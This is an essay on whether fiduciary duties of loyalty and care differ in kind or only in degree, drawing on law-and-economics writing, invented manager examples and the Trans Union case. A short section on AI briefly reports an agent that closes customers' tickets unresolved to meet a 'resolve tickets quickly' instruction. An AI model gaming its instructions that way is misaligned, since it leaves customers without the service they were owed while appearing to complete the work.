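# Do the Duties of Loyalty and Care Differ in Kind or Only in Degree?

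## The duties of loyalty and care, and the dispute over how they differ

A fiduciary holds discretionary power over the affairs of another person, the principal, and must use it for the principal's benefit. Trustees, company directors, guardians and lawyers are the standard examples. The law places two main duties on fiduciaries. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the principal and to avoid conflicts of interest and profits that the principal has not authorised. The duty of care requires them to act with the attention, skill and diligence that the role calls for.

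Law teachers usually treat loyalty and care as separate subjects. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Loyalty*, a chapter for students of American corporate law, says that, as a first approximation, care addresses simple mistakes and loyalty addresses conflicts of interest. *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1993) argues that no sharp line divides them, because both are unwritten contract terms that address a single problem, the cost of relying on an agent. Other theorists answer that loyalty is a different kind of duty, though they disagree about what makes it different.

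### One plot of land, two breaches

Suppose a father leaves $400,000 in trust for his eight-year-old daughter and names a family friend as trustee, to invest the money until she turns twenty-one. The friend spends $150,000 of it on a building plot worth $100,000.

In one version of the story, the seller is a stranger and the friend breaches the duty of care by overpaying because he never orders a valuation. The Kansas Legislature's *Prudent administration* (2021), which enacts a section of a model statute called the Uniform Trust Code, requires a trustee to act as a prudent person would and to exercise "reasonable care, skill, and caution". In the other version, the friend breaches the duty of loyalty by selling the trust a plot he owns himself, at the same price. The West Virginia Legislature's *Duty of loyalty*, which enacts another section of the code, requires a trustee to administer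 the trust solely in the interests of the beneficiaries. It also allows a beneficiary to undo a deal that the trustee made for his own account, unless an exception applies, such as authorisation in the terms of the trust.

The daughter is $50,000 poorer either way, which makes the idea of a single scale appealing. If the plot had been worth the full $150,000, she would have lost nothing, but either friend could still have been in breach. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she profits personally. A good return for the trust does not excuse her, because her fault was to make the decision while she had a stake of her own in it. On Lange's account, a fiduciary also breaches the duty of care if she could have learned something relevant and did not, even if her decision happens to be right. The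 two breaches do call for different remedies. A court can order the friend who sold his own land to hand over any profit he made, whether or not the daughter lost anything, but this remedy, called disgorgement, makes no sense for the friend who skipped the valuation, because he made no profit.

### Agency costs and unfinished contracts

Economists would call what the daughter stands to lose an agency cost. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an "agency relationship" as a contract in which one person, the principal, has another, the agent, act on their behalf and make some of the decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always choose what is best for the principal. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct (bonding costs), and the "residual loss", which is the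 money value of what the principal still loses from the agent's choices after both have spent what is sensible on monitoring and bonding. For the trust, an annual audit would be a monitoring cost, an insurance bond that the friend bought would be a bonding cost, and the $50,000 would be residual loss.

Residual loss is a sum of money, and the amount does not indicate whether the agent was greedy or lazy. Jensen and Meckling took their epigraph from Adam Smith, who grouped carelessness with extravagance when he complained in 1776 that "negligence and profusion" must prevail where directors manage other people's money.

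The definition, however, covers only losses that arise because the agent's interests differ from the principal's. A friend who skips the valuation because ordering one is a nuisance fits it, since he puts his own convenience ahead of the daughter's interests. A friend who orders the valuation, studies it for a week and misreads it fits less easily, because aligning his interests perfectly with hers would not have prevented the mistake. *Principal Costs*, a later theory of corporate governance, accordingly splits the costs of delegation into competence costs, which come from honest mistakes, and conflict costs, which come from disloyal conduct. Economic analysis therefore does not require treating the two duties as differing only in degree.

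Paying an agent by results narrows the gap between the agent's interests and the principal's but does not close it. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, adapts an example from Easterbrook and Fischel in which an estate agent on a 5 per cent commission could raise the price of a house by $1,000 with $100 worth of extra effort. An owner selling the house himself would make the effort and gain $900. The agent would receive only $50 for it, less than the effort costs, and so would not make it. The owner can seldom tell whether a disappointing sale reflects a lazy agent, an ambitious asking price or a slump. Selling the house to the agent would remove the incentive problem, but it would also end the agency relationship.

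The father also could not have protected his daughter with better instructions. He could not foresee how markets would move over thirteen years, and writing orders for even the contingencies he did foresee would have taken more time than it was worth. He also chose his friend for his judgment, and sufficiently detailed instructions would have stopped the friend from using it. Easterbrook and Fischel make the same point about investors and litigants, who know the result they want but have little idea how to get it, so a detailed contract would be absurd. The agent instead makes two general promises, to be loyal to the objective and to take care in pursuing it.

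In Sitkoff's account, the fiduciary is free to act in the moment, and the principal may later ask a court whether the action was in her interests. The court in effect completes the contract by asking what the parties would have agreed to if they had thought of the situation and negotiation had cost nothing. This imagined agreement is called the hypothetical bargain.

The method yields both duties when applied to the trust. The father would have insisted that the friend sell nothing of his own to the trust without permission, because the father could not check the price after his death and the friend would lose little by selling his plot to somebody else. He would not have insisted that the friend guarantee every investment, because the friend would have refused the job or charged a fee to match the risk. The two would have agreed on something like a promise to take the precautions of a prudent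 investor. Easterbrook and Fischel stress that a court makes principals worse off when it demands more of fiduciaries than the principals would pay for, since the fee rises.

This bargain involves less consent than the word suggests. Klass (2016), in *What If Fiduciary Obligations Are Like Contractual Ones?*, points out that the imagined negotiators are perfectly rational, fully informed and in no hurry, unlike any real father and friend. Their hypothetical agreement is used to identify the terms that serve both parties best, so the justification rests on welfare.

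### The contract claim and the degree claim

Easterbrook and Fischel defend two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, the contract claim, is that fiduciary duties are contract terms, mostly implied ones. People who accept it are called contractarians. The second, the degree view, is that breaches of loyalty and breaches of care differ only in degree, in such things as size, detectability and the cost of policing them. The opposing categorical view is that loyalty and care differ in kind.

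The debate is usually described only as a dispute over whether fiduciary relationships are contractual. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Fiduciary Gap* (2016), for example, contrasts contractarians, who see these relationships as a type of contract, with anti-contractarians, who see them as a class of their own. That dispute concerns the source and legal nature of the duties, and leaves open how loyalty and care relate to each other.

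Klass's distinction between contractual and fiduciary duties explains why a contractarian can hold the categorical view without contradiction. A duty is contractual because of how it arose, roughly through an agreement in which each side gives something in return. It is fiduciary because of the relationship it belongs to and what it requires. Klass compares the two categories to organic produce and leafy greens. "Organic" describes how a vegetable was grown, while "leafy green" describes what it is like, so we can't infer from two vegetables both being organic that they resemble each other. Similarly, a programmer's employment contract may include promises to write sound code and to keep the firm's secrets. Both are contract terms, but it would be odd to call one a larger or better hidden version of the other.

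Someone can also hold the degree view without accepting the contract claim. They might think that the law imposes both duties to protect vulnerable people, whatever anyone agreed, and still rank every breach by the harm it threatens. The trust example makes this position plausible because the daughter agreed to nothing. A lawyer will hesitate to call her position contractual, although Jensen and Meckling's broad use of "contract" would include it. Klass suggests reading the contract claim as a metaphor meant to prompt a search for similarities, since nobody proposes to apply all the technical rules of contract to trustees.

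Those who hold these views often add that the parties may vary the duties as they please, but that claim also needs its own argument. Klass observes that ideal negotiators might choose terms that real people, short of time or information, would bargain away to their detriment. Sitkoff, who works within the economic tradition, says that Easterbrook and Fischel were wrong to call all the rules of trust law freely variable, because no clause can allow a trustee to act in bad faith.

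Patterns in the law alone do not settle the dispute between the degree view and the categorical view. Open Casebook reports that the courts of Delaware, the leading American jurisdiction for company law, police self-dealing vigilantly and are unreceptive to claims about honest mistakes. A categorical theorist sees two different wrongs, while a defender of the degree view sees one kind of loss that judges can stop easily in some cases but not in others. Rhee (2026), in *A Theory of Calibrated Fiduciary Duties in Firms*, finds that the laws governing different types of firm state the same duty of loyalty but sharply different duties of care, which looks like evidence for two kinds of duty. Rhee nevertheless argues that a single fiduciary rule governs all of them.

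### Content, justification and state of mind

"Different in kind" can mean at least three things, and a theorist who establishes one of them has not thereby established the others.

The duties may differ in what they require. Care governs how well the fiduciary does the job, while loyalty governs whose interests the job serves. In the building plot example, a proper valuation would have put the careless purchase right, but the friend who sells his own land would need permission however many valuations he commissioned. This difference is the easiest to show and perhaps the least damaging to the degree view. Its defenders can accept that the law imposes two distinct requirements and still maintain that both serve to reduce the same cost.

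A difference in justification would go deeper. Sitkoff argues that, moral language aside, fiduciary law works mainly by deterrence, and Easterbrook and Fischel wrote of fiduciary duties that "they have no moral footing". Galoob and Leib, in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, call those who take this view of loyalty amoralists. Moralists hold that the legal duty has a real connection to loyalty as a moral value. But moralism alone doesn't establish that loyalty and care differ in kind. Neglecting a child's inheritance is also a moral failing, so moralists still have to show that loyalty has a justification that care lacks.

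The third difference concerns the state of mind required for a breach. For care the answer is fairly settled. Sitkoff describes the standard as objective: the court compares the fiduciary with a reasonable or prudent person in the same position, or with a prudent expert if the principal hired an expert. A trustee who honestly did his best but fell short of that standard is still in breach. Loyalty would differ sharply if it required a bad motive, because the court would then have to examine the fiduciary's motives. But on Lange's account a conflict of interest is a breach whatever the fiduciary intended, since nobody can rely on judgment exercised under a conflict. On that account, the third difference shrinks or disappears. Defenders of the categorical view who locate disloyalty in motive must therefore excuse the honest trustee with a conflict. If they want to condemn him, they must base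 the difference in kind on something other than state of mind.

### Intent and capability in AI systems

AI safety researchers rely on a similar pair of ideas, intent alignment and capability. A system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds. Its capability is what it can achieve when it tries, and includes the accuracy of its beliefs. Loyalty resembles intent, and care resembles capability, which in a person we would call competence. Courts have long sorted the failures of human agents under these two duties, but Easterbrook and Fischel deny that a sharp line separates them. Their challenge bears on any proposal to assess a system's intent separately from its capability.

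Several writers have used agency law to analyse AI. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats loyalty as a matter of ensuring that AI agents act in their users' best interests, but does not claim that the law applies to them directly. The *Restatement* of 2006, a leading American summary of agency law, holds that a computer program cannot at present be an agent in the legal sense. The problem of incomplete instructions carries over readily to AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that is told to "resolve tickets quickly" and closes customers' requests unresolved. It adds that incentive pay, the standard remedy for managers, does not work on such an agent. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer science has robust ways of thinking about incomplete instructions but has under-theorised loyalty.

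Lange, who places the duties on the developer and takes no side on the contract claim, describes a case near the line between the two duties. A developer trains an assistant on users' satisfaction ratings, which are an imperfect proxy for their interests. At first this is a problem of competence, which falls under the duty of care. It can become a problem of loyalty once the developer knows that the proxy fails but does not correct it because doing so would reduce engagement, even if the ratings and the assistant's answers stay the same.

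## A manager who works too little and a manager who pays himself too much

The degree view rests largely on a comparison between two managers who cost their shareholders the same amount. The comparison appears in Easterbrook and Fischel's *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), but Fischel and Michael Bradley had already made it in *The Role of Liability Rules and the Derivative Suit in Corporate Law* (1986). They saw no difference between working "less hard than promised at a given level of compensation" and drawing more pay than agreed for the same work. In their terms, the idle manager breaches the duty of care and the overpaid one breaches the duty of loyalty. Both breaches are agency costs, or "conflicts of interest in an economic sense", and both make shareholders poorer.

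Fischel and Bradley were attacking draft rules from the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and academics that proposes legal reforms. The rules covered derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, often against its own managers. They capped damages for breaches of care and made claims of disloyalty harder for a court to dismiss. The drafters reasoned that markets, peer pressure and public disclosure normally keep managers careful without much litigation. Fischel and Bradley doubted that these pressures deter idleness any better than they deter cheating. They argued that a company can check a manager's pay more easily than his effort, and that excess leisure is probably the largest single source of agency costs.

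### Three managers and the same $100,000

Suppose three companies each hire a manager for $500,000 a year to work 50 hours a week, and each hour of work is worth exactly what the company pays for it. Each weekly hour, worked for a year, is then worth $10,000. Ann works 40 hours a week but draws her full salary, so her shareholders pay for $100,000 of work they never receive. Bill works his 50 hours but arranges for the company to pay him $600,000. Carol works 50 hours and takes $500,000, but she loses the company $100,000 by signing a supply contract that a competent manager would have known to refuse.

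Ann and Bill cost the company the same amount only if her work is worth exactly her wage. If it earned the company twice her wage, her missing hours would cost $200,000, while Bill's extra pay would still cost $100,000. If the last ten hours of a long week achieve little, Ann does less damage than Bill. All of this is consistent with the degree view, on which breaches can differ in size.

Owning shares would also affect Ann and Bill differently. Suppose Ann values ten free hours a week at $60,000 a year. If she owned a tenth of the shares, her idleness would cost her $10,000 and she would still prefer it, but with more than 60 per cent she would work the full week. Bill gains from overpaying himself as long as anyone else owns part of the company, so shares alone would not stop him. A penalty of more than $100,000 would, if he were certain to incur it. The difference is again one of degree,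 because some change in rewards and penalties would alter the conduct of each.

Economists use a manager who owns the whole company as their benchmark. As *Principal Costs* summarises Jensen and Meckling's model, managers who share the profits with investors have reason to work less and take more for themselves than they would as sole owners. If Ann, Bill and Carol were each the sole owner, Ann would bear the full $100,000 cost of her free time and would go back to work. Bill would only be moving money between his own accounts. Carol would sign the same contract and lose $100,000 of her own money.

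The comparison therefore covers Ann and Bill but not Carol, although the duty of care does cover her because its standard is objective. By using the idle manager as their example of a breach of care, Fischel and Bradley chose the kind of breach that most resembles disloyalty. On their argument, deliberate carelessness is a kind of disloyalty, but honest incompetence is not.

A defender of the degree view could answer that incentives can also change what incompetent people do. A bonus might persuade Carol to take a course in contract law or consult somebody who knows the supplier. If she skipped the course because it was dull, her failing is the same as Ann's, except that she neglected study instead of office hours. If she knew she was unfit for the job and hid it to get the salary, her interests conflicted with the company's from the day she applied. Excluding these cases leaves fewer examples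 of honest incompetence, perhaps far fewer, but some remain, because somebody who has studied, consulted others and tried as hard as any reward could make her try may still misjudge a contract.

### Carelessness on purpose

Brooks (2018), in *Loyalty and Agency in Economic Theory*, draws the line where the three cases suggest it should go. He counts any intentional failure to take adequate care as a breach of loyalty, along with self-dealing and the betrayal of confidences. He acknowledges that this use of "loyalty" is broader than the usual one in fiduciary law, where courts sometimes treat the lesser duties as part of loyalty and sometimes as separate. On his definition, Ann and Bill are disloyal, but Carol is not, because she never chose to do her job badly.

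Fischel and Bradley conclude from the similarity between the two managers that the boundary between the duties is unclear. Brooks starts from the same similarity but keeps a boundary, moving it so that it divides what lawyers call the duty of care.

Carol's case does not depend on assuming that everyone is selfish. Brooks writes in his survey of economic theories that in most models of principals and agents, agents always follow their own interests, and only rewards and penalties keep them in line. A smaller literature, he notes, treats loyalty as part of a person's character, which employers can look for when they hire and which schools and academies can instil. If the three companies could choose managers who valued loyalty for its own sake, Ann would work her 50 hours unwatched, and Bill would leave the extra $100,000 alone. But Carol's contract would be just as bad, and a company that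 selected only for loyalty might hire several managers like her.

However, some conduct that responds to incentives is not intentional. Suppose a manager drifts from working 50 hours a week to 40 over several years without ever deciding to work less, but would have noticed at once if her bonus had depended on her hours. An economist would call the loss an agency cost, because a better contract would have prevented it. Under Brooks's definition she has a defence, since she did not intend to neglect anything. Much real carelessness is probably like this, and calling deliberate neglect disloyal does not settle how to classify unintended neglect.

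Ann and Bill may not be equally to blame, even though their conduct is economically alike. Brooks recounts an exchange about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take advantage when somebody else bears the cost. A critic told the economist Kenneth Arrow that moral hazard was rational behaviour and had little to do with morality. Arrow answered that Judas no doubt made a tidy profit too, and that people were not necessarily wrong to judge him as they did. A categorical theorist can similarly reply that, although Ann and Bill both acted on self-interest and caused equal losses, taking money may still be a different wrong from withholding effort.

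### Conflict costs and competence costs

Economists have also objected to the single scale. In *Principal Costs*, Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire complain that theorists of corporate law concentrate on losses from managers' self-interest and play down losses from their honest mistakes. They call the first kind conflict costs and the second competence costs, and they apply the distinction to investors who exercise control as well as to managers. Shirking and diverting money both create conflict costs, so Ann and Bill remain in the same category, while Carol's loss is a competence cost.

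They separate the two because owners often accept more of one in order to have less of the other. Many people who own an entire company still hire a manager, so pooling capital cannot be the only reason to delegate control. Suppose an heir owns a factory outright and would make $300,000 worth of mistakes a year by running it himself. Salaries aside, he gains $200,000 by handing it to Carol. But he also takes on the risk that his manager will behave like Ann or Bill, which he did not face while he ran the factory himself. To explain why he hired a manager, he has to count the two kinds of loss separately.

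The two costs also call for different responses. A board worried about Ann or Bill will look at pay, audits and share ownership, while a board worried about Carol will look at recruitment, training and the size of the decisions it leaves to her. This is good evidence that incompetence and conflict have different causes, but not that they lack a common measure. Goshen and Squire themselves hold that the best arrangement for a company minimizes the total of all these costs, and adding them up requires expressing them in the same units. A defender of the degree view can therefore accept the split and still insist that a dollar lost to incompetence counts the same as a dollar lost to conflict.

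It is harder for that defender to accept the split and still say that loyalty and care differ only in degree. Goshen and Squire's line separates Ann from Carol, while the legal duty of care covers both. The economic distinction therefore does not match the legal one, but it still separates kinds of failure.

### Takings that markets cannot punish

Fischel and Bradley thought that lawsuits do little to discipline the managers of public companies. They made an exception for large one-off frauds, and they never claimed that courts should treat every breach alike.

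Their reasoning begins with repeat dealing. An agent gains by performing badly when the immediate gain exceeds the present value of what he will lose later. A travelling street vendor who will never meet his customers again has little to lose by lying about his goods. The manager of a public company has more to lose, because investors pay less for shares in a company they distrust, and employers judge its former managers by the share price.

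This discipline fails when a manager can take enough money at once. Suppose that getting caught taking $100,000 would cut Bill's earnings by $30,000 a year for ten years. At 5 per cent interest, that loss is worth about $232,000 today, so he would be foolish to take the money. Now suppose he could take $5 million from the company in one afternoon. Even if nobody ever employed him again, ten years of lost salary at $500,000 a year would be worth only about $3.9 million today. That is the heaviest penalty the labour market can impose, so the deterrent has to come from a lawsuit or a prosecution.

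Ann cannot withhold more than a year's work in a year, and the loss builds up slowly enough for a board to notice and replace her. But a manager who steals can take as much as the company owns. Fischel and Bradley observe that, criminal law aside, managers could in theory distribute all the company's assets to themselves if there were no derivative suits.

The exception depends on the size and timing of the gain, as the degree view would predict. It also covers conduct that brings the manager no money, because Fischel and Bradley count destroying a company's assets to fend off a hostile takeover as a one-off fraud. Managers near retirement pose a milder version of the same problem because they have few future earnings at stake. Fischel and Bradley suggest paying these managers a lump sum on retirement, but only if their work has been satisfactory.

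Their reasons for distrusting lawsuits in ordinary cases apply mostly to claims about care. Managers work in teams and markets move unpredictably, so a court can seldom tell whether a bad year came from idleness, poor judgment or bad luck. Shareholders also sue after failures, not successes, so judges see an unrepresentative sample and are tempted to infer a bad decision from a bad result. The prospect of such errors discourages managers from taking worthwhile risks. For example, a project that costs $1 million and has an even chance of returning $3 million or nothing is worth $500,000 on average. Shareholders with stakes in many companies will want it, but a manager who might have to pay for the failure himself will turn it down.

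Punishing Carol for her result could thus cost the shareholders more than her mistakes do. American courts largely avoid this through the business judgment rule, under which they decline to review the merits of many managerial decisions. The rule also protects Ann, because a court that doesn't look closely at decisions like Carol's contract won't discover how many hours Ann worked.

### What a court can see

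Scott (1986) replied to the article in *The Role of Preconceptions in Policy Analysis in Law*. He agreed that lawsuits over carelessness probably do more harm than good, but objected that nearly all of Fischel and Bradley's case against lawsuits concerned care, and that they had extended the conclusion to loyalty without much argument. They had called the distinction between the duties "artificial" in an earlier draft, but in the published version they say only that it is not at all clear.

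Scott considers loafing on the job a boundary case. It can be described as inadequate effort or as taking extra pay, but doubt about which description to use does not prove that the two concepts are the same. Most breaches lie far from the boundary, with theft at one extreme and poor business judgment at the other. Carol is much closer to the poor-judgment extreme than Ann is. This objection does not refute the degree view, since points at opposite ends of a scale are also far apart, but it does show that a comparison of two managers cannot represent everything the two duties cover.

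Scott classifies Ann's idleness by the legal consequences of the label. If a court calls it a breach of care, it leaves her to market discipline. Scott thinks this is the right result, because her colleagues can see when she isn't in her office, while a judge cannot reconstruct years of effort and attention. He groups idleness with incompetence because a court would have the same trouble judging either, without claiming that the two are morally or psychologically alike.

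Bill is harder to police if he hides what he takes. Fischel and Bradley are surely right that a board can read a salary of $600,000 more easily than it can measure effort. But suppose Bill draws the agreed $500,000 and has the company rent a warehouse from his brother at $100,000 a year above the market rate. Neither his colleagues nor investors are likely to notice. According to Scott, somebody needs a financial reason to look for such deals, and the plaintiff's lawyer has one. The threat of a suit also pushes managers towards open forms of pay, which boards and markets can police. The court's task is manageable too, since it can compare the rent on one lease with the rent on similar warehouses.

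These are strong reasons to enforce the duties differently. They are all consistent with the degree view, because they concern how visible a breach is, who has a motive to find it and how reliably a judge can assess it. Scott defends the distinction as useful for designing the law, which is a weaker claim than that loyalty and care differ in kind. He comes closer to the categorical view when he writes that disloyalty usually involves a knowing appropriation, while carelessness involves neglect or incompetence even where nobody profits. But Ann also acts knowingly, since she is aware that she is staying at home.

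Both sides cited share prices as evidence. Fischel and Bradley examined 48 rulings on whether a derivative suit could go ahead and measured how much each company's shares moved after accounting for the wider market. On the day of the ruling, shares fell by an average of 0.7 per cent when the court dismissed the suit and rose by 1.1 per cent when it let the suit continue. Over the following days the movements became indistinguishable from chance, as did the results for the 17 cases that alleged disloyalty. Fischel and Bradley concluded that investors place little value on derivative suits for breach of either duty.

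Scott and a research assistant corrected some of the data and re-sorted the cases by whether the plaintiffs accused managers of enriching themselves. In 17 rulings that ended such suits, shares fell by 1.0 per cent on the day and by 1.7 per cent over two days. In 21 rulings that ended other suits, they fell by 0.4 per cent on the day, which could easily have been chance. Scott took this as support for the view that investors value suits about self-dealing, but the evidence is too thin to favour either side. The gap between the two groups on the day of the ruling is smaller than its standard error, so the figures do not show that investors distinguish between the duties. Many of the other suits also concerned illegal payments such as foreign bribes, which may have made money for the company and are poor examples of carelessness.

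### How the duties vary between relationships

By 1993 Easterbrook and Fischel had extended the argument beyond company managers. Critics had objected that economics could not explain what courts do with fiduciary duties. Easterbrook and Fischel responded with a list of relationships that courts or commentators call "fiduciary", or have considered calling "fiduciary", and noted what each requires. The table condenses most of the list.

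| Relationship | Loyalty | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee to beneficiary | Act solely for the beneficiary | A high standard of prudence |
| Lawyer to client | As strict as a trustee's | Ordinary diligence |
| Partner to partner | Weaker, since partners often have other ventures | Diligence, but less strict than a trustee's |
| Company manager to shareholders | Strong | Weak, because of the business judgment rule |
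| Investment adviser to client | Limited to avoiding conflicts in the transaction | Reasonable diligence |
| Union to employee | Strong; the union may not accept payments from employers | Little beyond a duty of fair representation |
| Lender to borrower | None; a bank may lend to the borrower's rival | Restraint in the timing of credit withdrawals |
| Franchisor to franchisee | None; the franchisor may open a competing business | Not to exploit dependence on the brand |

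Remedies vary too. Trustees face disgorgement, while a lawyer ordinarily pays for the client's loss and most of the others face only light sanctions.

Easterbrook and Fischel use the list to show that no single moral principle lies behind fiduciary law. They argue that if the duty of loyalty simply enforced honesty, it should require much the same of everybody. A contractual account predicts variety, because the hypothetical bargain differs from one relationship to the next. They therefore use the list mainly to support the contractual account, and it bears only indirectly on the view that loyalty and care differ only in degree.

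The explanations given for the entries all concern cost. A trustee can spread investments cheaply, so a strict standard of prudence protects the beneficiary at little expense, whereas business partners join together to take specialised risks. Company managers owe duties to shareholders but not to the company's lenders, who can protect themselves by writing detailed contracts. Clients cannot easily judge a lawyer's effort by watching or from the result of the case, so lawyers owe strict loyalty. Stockbrokers owe less because their clients can easily check their work against the market price. The law also lets company managers make some deals on their own account, as a reward for seeking out new opportunities. It forbids trustees to do so because passive, diversified investment serves a trust better.

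Unions don't fit the pattern well. Employees cannot bargain individually once a union represents them, which seems to call for a demanding duty of care, yet courts leave unions a great deal of freedom. Easterbrook and Fischel concede the difficulty but suggest that members may prefer their union to spend its limited money on other things, such as a strike fund, than on representing each of them more thoroughly. They may be right, but their explanation is hard to prove wrong if they can appeal to unstated preferences whenever the pattern fails.

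The list is a problem for anyone who thinks fiduciary law imposes one uniform standard of selflessness, but a categorical theorist need not think so. A lawyer undertakes to run a client's case, and a bank undertakes to lend money. The bank may serve the borrower's rival because it never agreed to put the borrower's interests first, and one could reasonably deny that it is a fiduciary at all. On this reading, loyalty means the same thing in every relationship but governs more of the agent's conduct in some than in others.

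The two columns also do not rise and fall together. Company managers owe strong loyalty and weak care, while a lender owes no loyalty but some care. A defender of the degree view can explain each combination by the cost of policing it, but the explanation then needs two measures of strictness for each relationship instead of one. Some entries under care are also odd. A bank that withdraws credit when the borrower is most exposed, or a franchisor that squeezes a franchisee who depends on its brand, may have acted with great attention and skill. Like Ann's idleness, this is deliberate conduct that harms the other party, and it appears under care largely because the relationship has no duty of loyalty.

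Carol's liability also changes from row to row. As a trustee, she would have to repay a $100,000 loss that a prudent person would have avoided, while as a company manager she would very probably pay nothing. Easterbrook and Fischel can explain that difference by the cost of diversifying and the value of taking risks, without referring to her honesty, which is the same in both jobs.

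## The sale of Trans Union and the waiver of liability for carelessness

In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for carelessness, although nobody accused them of self-dealing. The following year the state's legislature let companies waive directors' liability for carelessness in advance, but not for disloyalty. American company law therefore seems to treat loyalty and care as different in kind, and anyone who thinks they differ only in degree has to explain why the law lets companies waive liability for one and not the other.

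### Two hours on a Saturday

Trans Union leased railway wagons. Its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was close to the retirement age of 65 when he suggested in September 1980 that the investor Jay Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share. The shares were trading at about $37. According to the court's opinion in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the $55 figure came from calculating whether a buyer who borrowed the money could repay it out of the company's cash flow, and nobody had worked out what the company was worth.

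Van Gorkom called a board meeting for Saturday 20 September with a day's notice, and most of the directors arrived without knowing its purpose. He spoke for about 20 minutes. The directors had no written valuation and no time to study the merger agreement, and they did not ask how he had arrived at the price. The finance chief told them $55 was at the bottom of the fair range. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he hosted for the opening of the Chicago opera season, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

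The shareholders voted for the sale by a large majority, but one of them, Alden Smith, sued. The court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves before deciding. Their fault resembled that of the trustee who bought a building plot without a valuation. The court sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the shares had been worth more than $55, but the parties settled first, for $23.5 million. The directors' insurer paid about $10 million, and the buyer's side paid nearly all the rest.

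### What a company may forgive in advance

The ruling alarmed directors because courts had almost never made them pay for a bad decision. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A plaintiff who cannot rebut the presumption will almost always lose, however foolish the decision was. Trans Union's directors lost the rule's protection because of how they reached their decision, not because $55 was a bad price. Rhee treats the case as the leading statement of the principle that a director's duty of care covers only the process of deciding.

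Even a poor process seldom leads to liability. In *Why agents need discretion*, Engert and Goldlücke (2013) describe the case of Michael Ovitz, whom Disney hired as its president in 1995. A board committee approved the main terms of his contract in a one-hour meeting that also dealt with other business. Disney dismissed him fourteen months later with a payment of $130 million. The Delaware courts found that the committee had fallen far short of best practice, but they held no director liable.

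Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's company statute, enacted in 1986, allows a company's charter to free its directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. The charter cannot remove liability for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law, or deals that gave a director an improper personal benefit. Large companies routinely adopt the waiver. Their shareholders can still ask a court to stop a careless deal before it closes, but they cannot collect damages from the directors afterwards.

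Whether a charter can waive liability seems to depend on the kind of breach, and does not depend on the size of the loss. A charter may excuse directors who lose $500 million through gross negligence, but not a director who makes $50,000 by cheating the company. If these breaches differed only in degree, one would expect the statute to allow waivers only for the smaller ones.

### A second source of information

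Lawyers usually defend the waiver by arguing that liability would deter directors from taking worthwhile risks. In *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?*, Spamann (2015) replies that a company could avoid this problem by setting the amount of liability low enough and adjusting directors' pay to match. He concludes that only the cost of litigation can justify a complete waiver, which fits the view that the two duties differ only in degree.

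His argument begins with the informativeness principle from contract theory. A principal who cannot observe what an agent does has to rely on signals such as the share price. Any further signal that carries information about the agent's action is worth using if it is free, even if it is very noisy, as long as the principal weights it suitably. A court's judgment is one such signal. Judges make mistakes, but share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the directors, and managers can inflate profits by cutting useful research. A court can also read internal memos and forecasts that investors never see.

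Suppose that preparing a decision properly takes effort that a director would pay $30,000 to avoid. The share price falls 30 per cent of the time after a well-prepared decision and 60 per cent of the time after a badly prepared one. If the company can observe only the share price, it has to cut her pay by $100,000 whenever the price falls to deter carelessness. Carelessness then raises her chance of a pay cut by 30 percentage points, which costs her $30,000 on average, the same as the value of the effort she saves. But a careful director still loses $100,000 in three cases out of ten through bad luck, and she will want higher pay for accepting that risk.

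Now suppose a court reviews the decision whenever the price falls. It finds fault with 80 per cent of the badly prepared decisions and, mistakenly, with 20 per cent of the well-prepared ones. The company can drop the pay cut and rely on damages alone. A careless director would pay damages in 48 per cent of cases (80 per cent of 60 per cent) and a careful one in 6 per cent (20 per cent of 30 per cent), so damages of about $71,500 are enough to make care worthwhile. The incentive is as strong as before, but the careful director now has a 6 per cent chance of losing $71,500 instead of a 30 per cent chance of losing $100,000, so she will accept lower pay and the shareholders will keep the difference.

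The director in this example is liable for only part of the loss, about 0.14 per cent if the decision lost the company $50 million. Spamann suggests that a chief executive might owe 1 per cent of the loss that a court finds, and other directors 0.1 per cent. Full liability could ruin a careful director whom the court misjudged, so good candidates would refuse to serve or demand very high pay.

Even a much less accurate court would be of some use. Suppose it finds fault with 55 per cent of badly prepared decisions and 45 per cent of well-prepared ones. The company could then cut the director's pay by $67,000 after any fall in the share price and raise the penalty to $118,000 if the court finds fault. This gives her the same incentive as the original pay cut, but the average penalty for a careful director drops from $30,000 to about $27,000 and varies slightly less. The improvement is small,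 so the company would not pay much for it.

### What the information costs

Litigation is expensive. The trial over Ovitz's payment lasted 37 days, and Spamann estimates that lawyers' fees and other expenses in such cases can exceed $10 million. He thinks large companies lose more from the time their senior managers spend on a case. If a week of the chief executive's full attention adds 0.1 per cent to the value of a $50 billion company, a week lost to giving evidence costs $50 million. Plaintiffs' lawyers also choose cases for the money they can recover rather than the effect on directors' conduct, so much of the spending goes on the wrong cases.

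A court's opinion is usually of little benefit in a listed company, because the share price is already a fair guide to how well directors are doing. Elections, takeovers and concern for their reputations also restrain them. Judges have less evidence of normal practice than when they assess a doctor. Many surgeons perform the same operation and can testify to how it is usually done, but few companies face the same strategic choices as Google.

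This reasoning favours liability in private companies, charities and trusts. They have no share price, so a court's opinion adds more, which fits the strict standard of prudence that the law applies to trustees. Liability also becomes more useful the more the agent's interests diverge from the principal's. On Spamann's account, a fondness for company jets and a reluctance to close an old factory are conflicts of interest too. The conflicts that lawyers place under the duty of loyalty are only more extreme, and liability for them is "merely one end of a spectrum".

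The example below uses invented figures to apply one test to three decisions at one company. Each expected loss is what remains after the effects of pay, elections and reputation.

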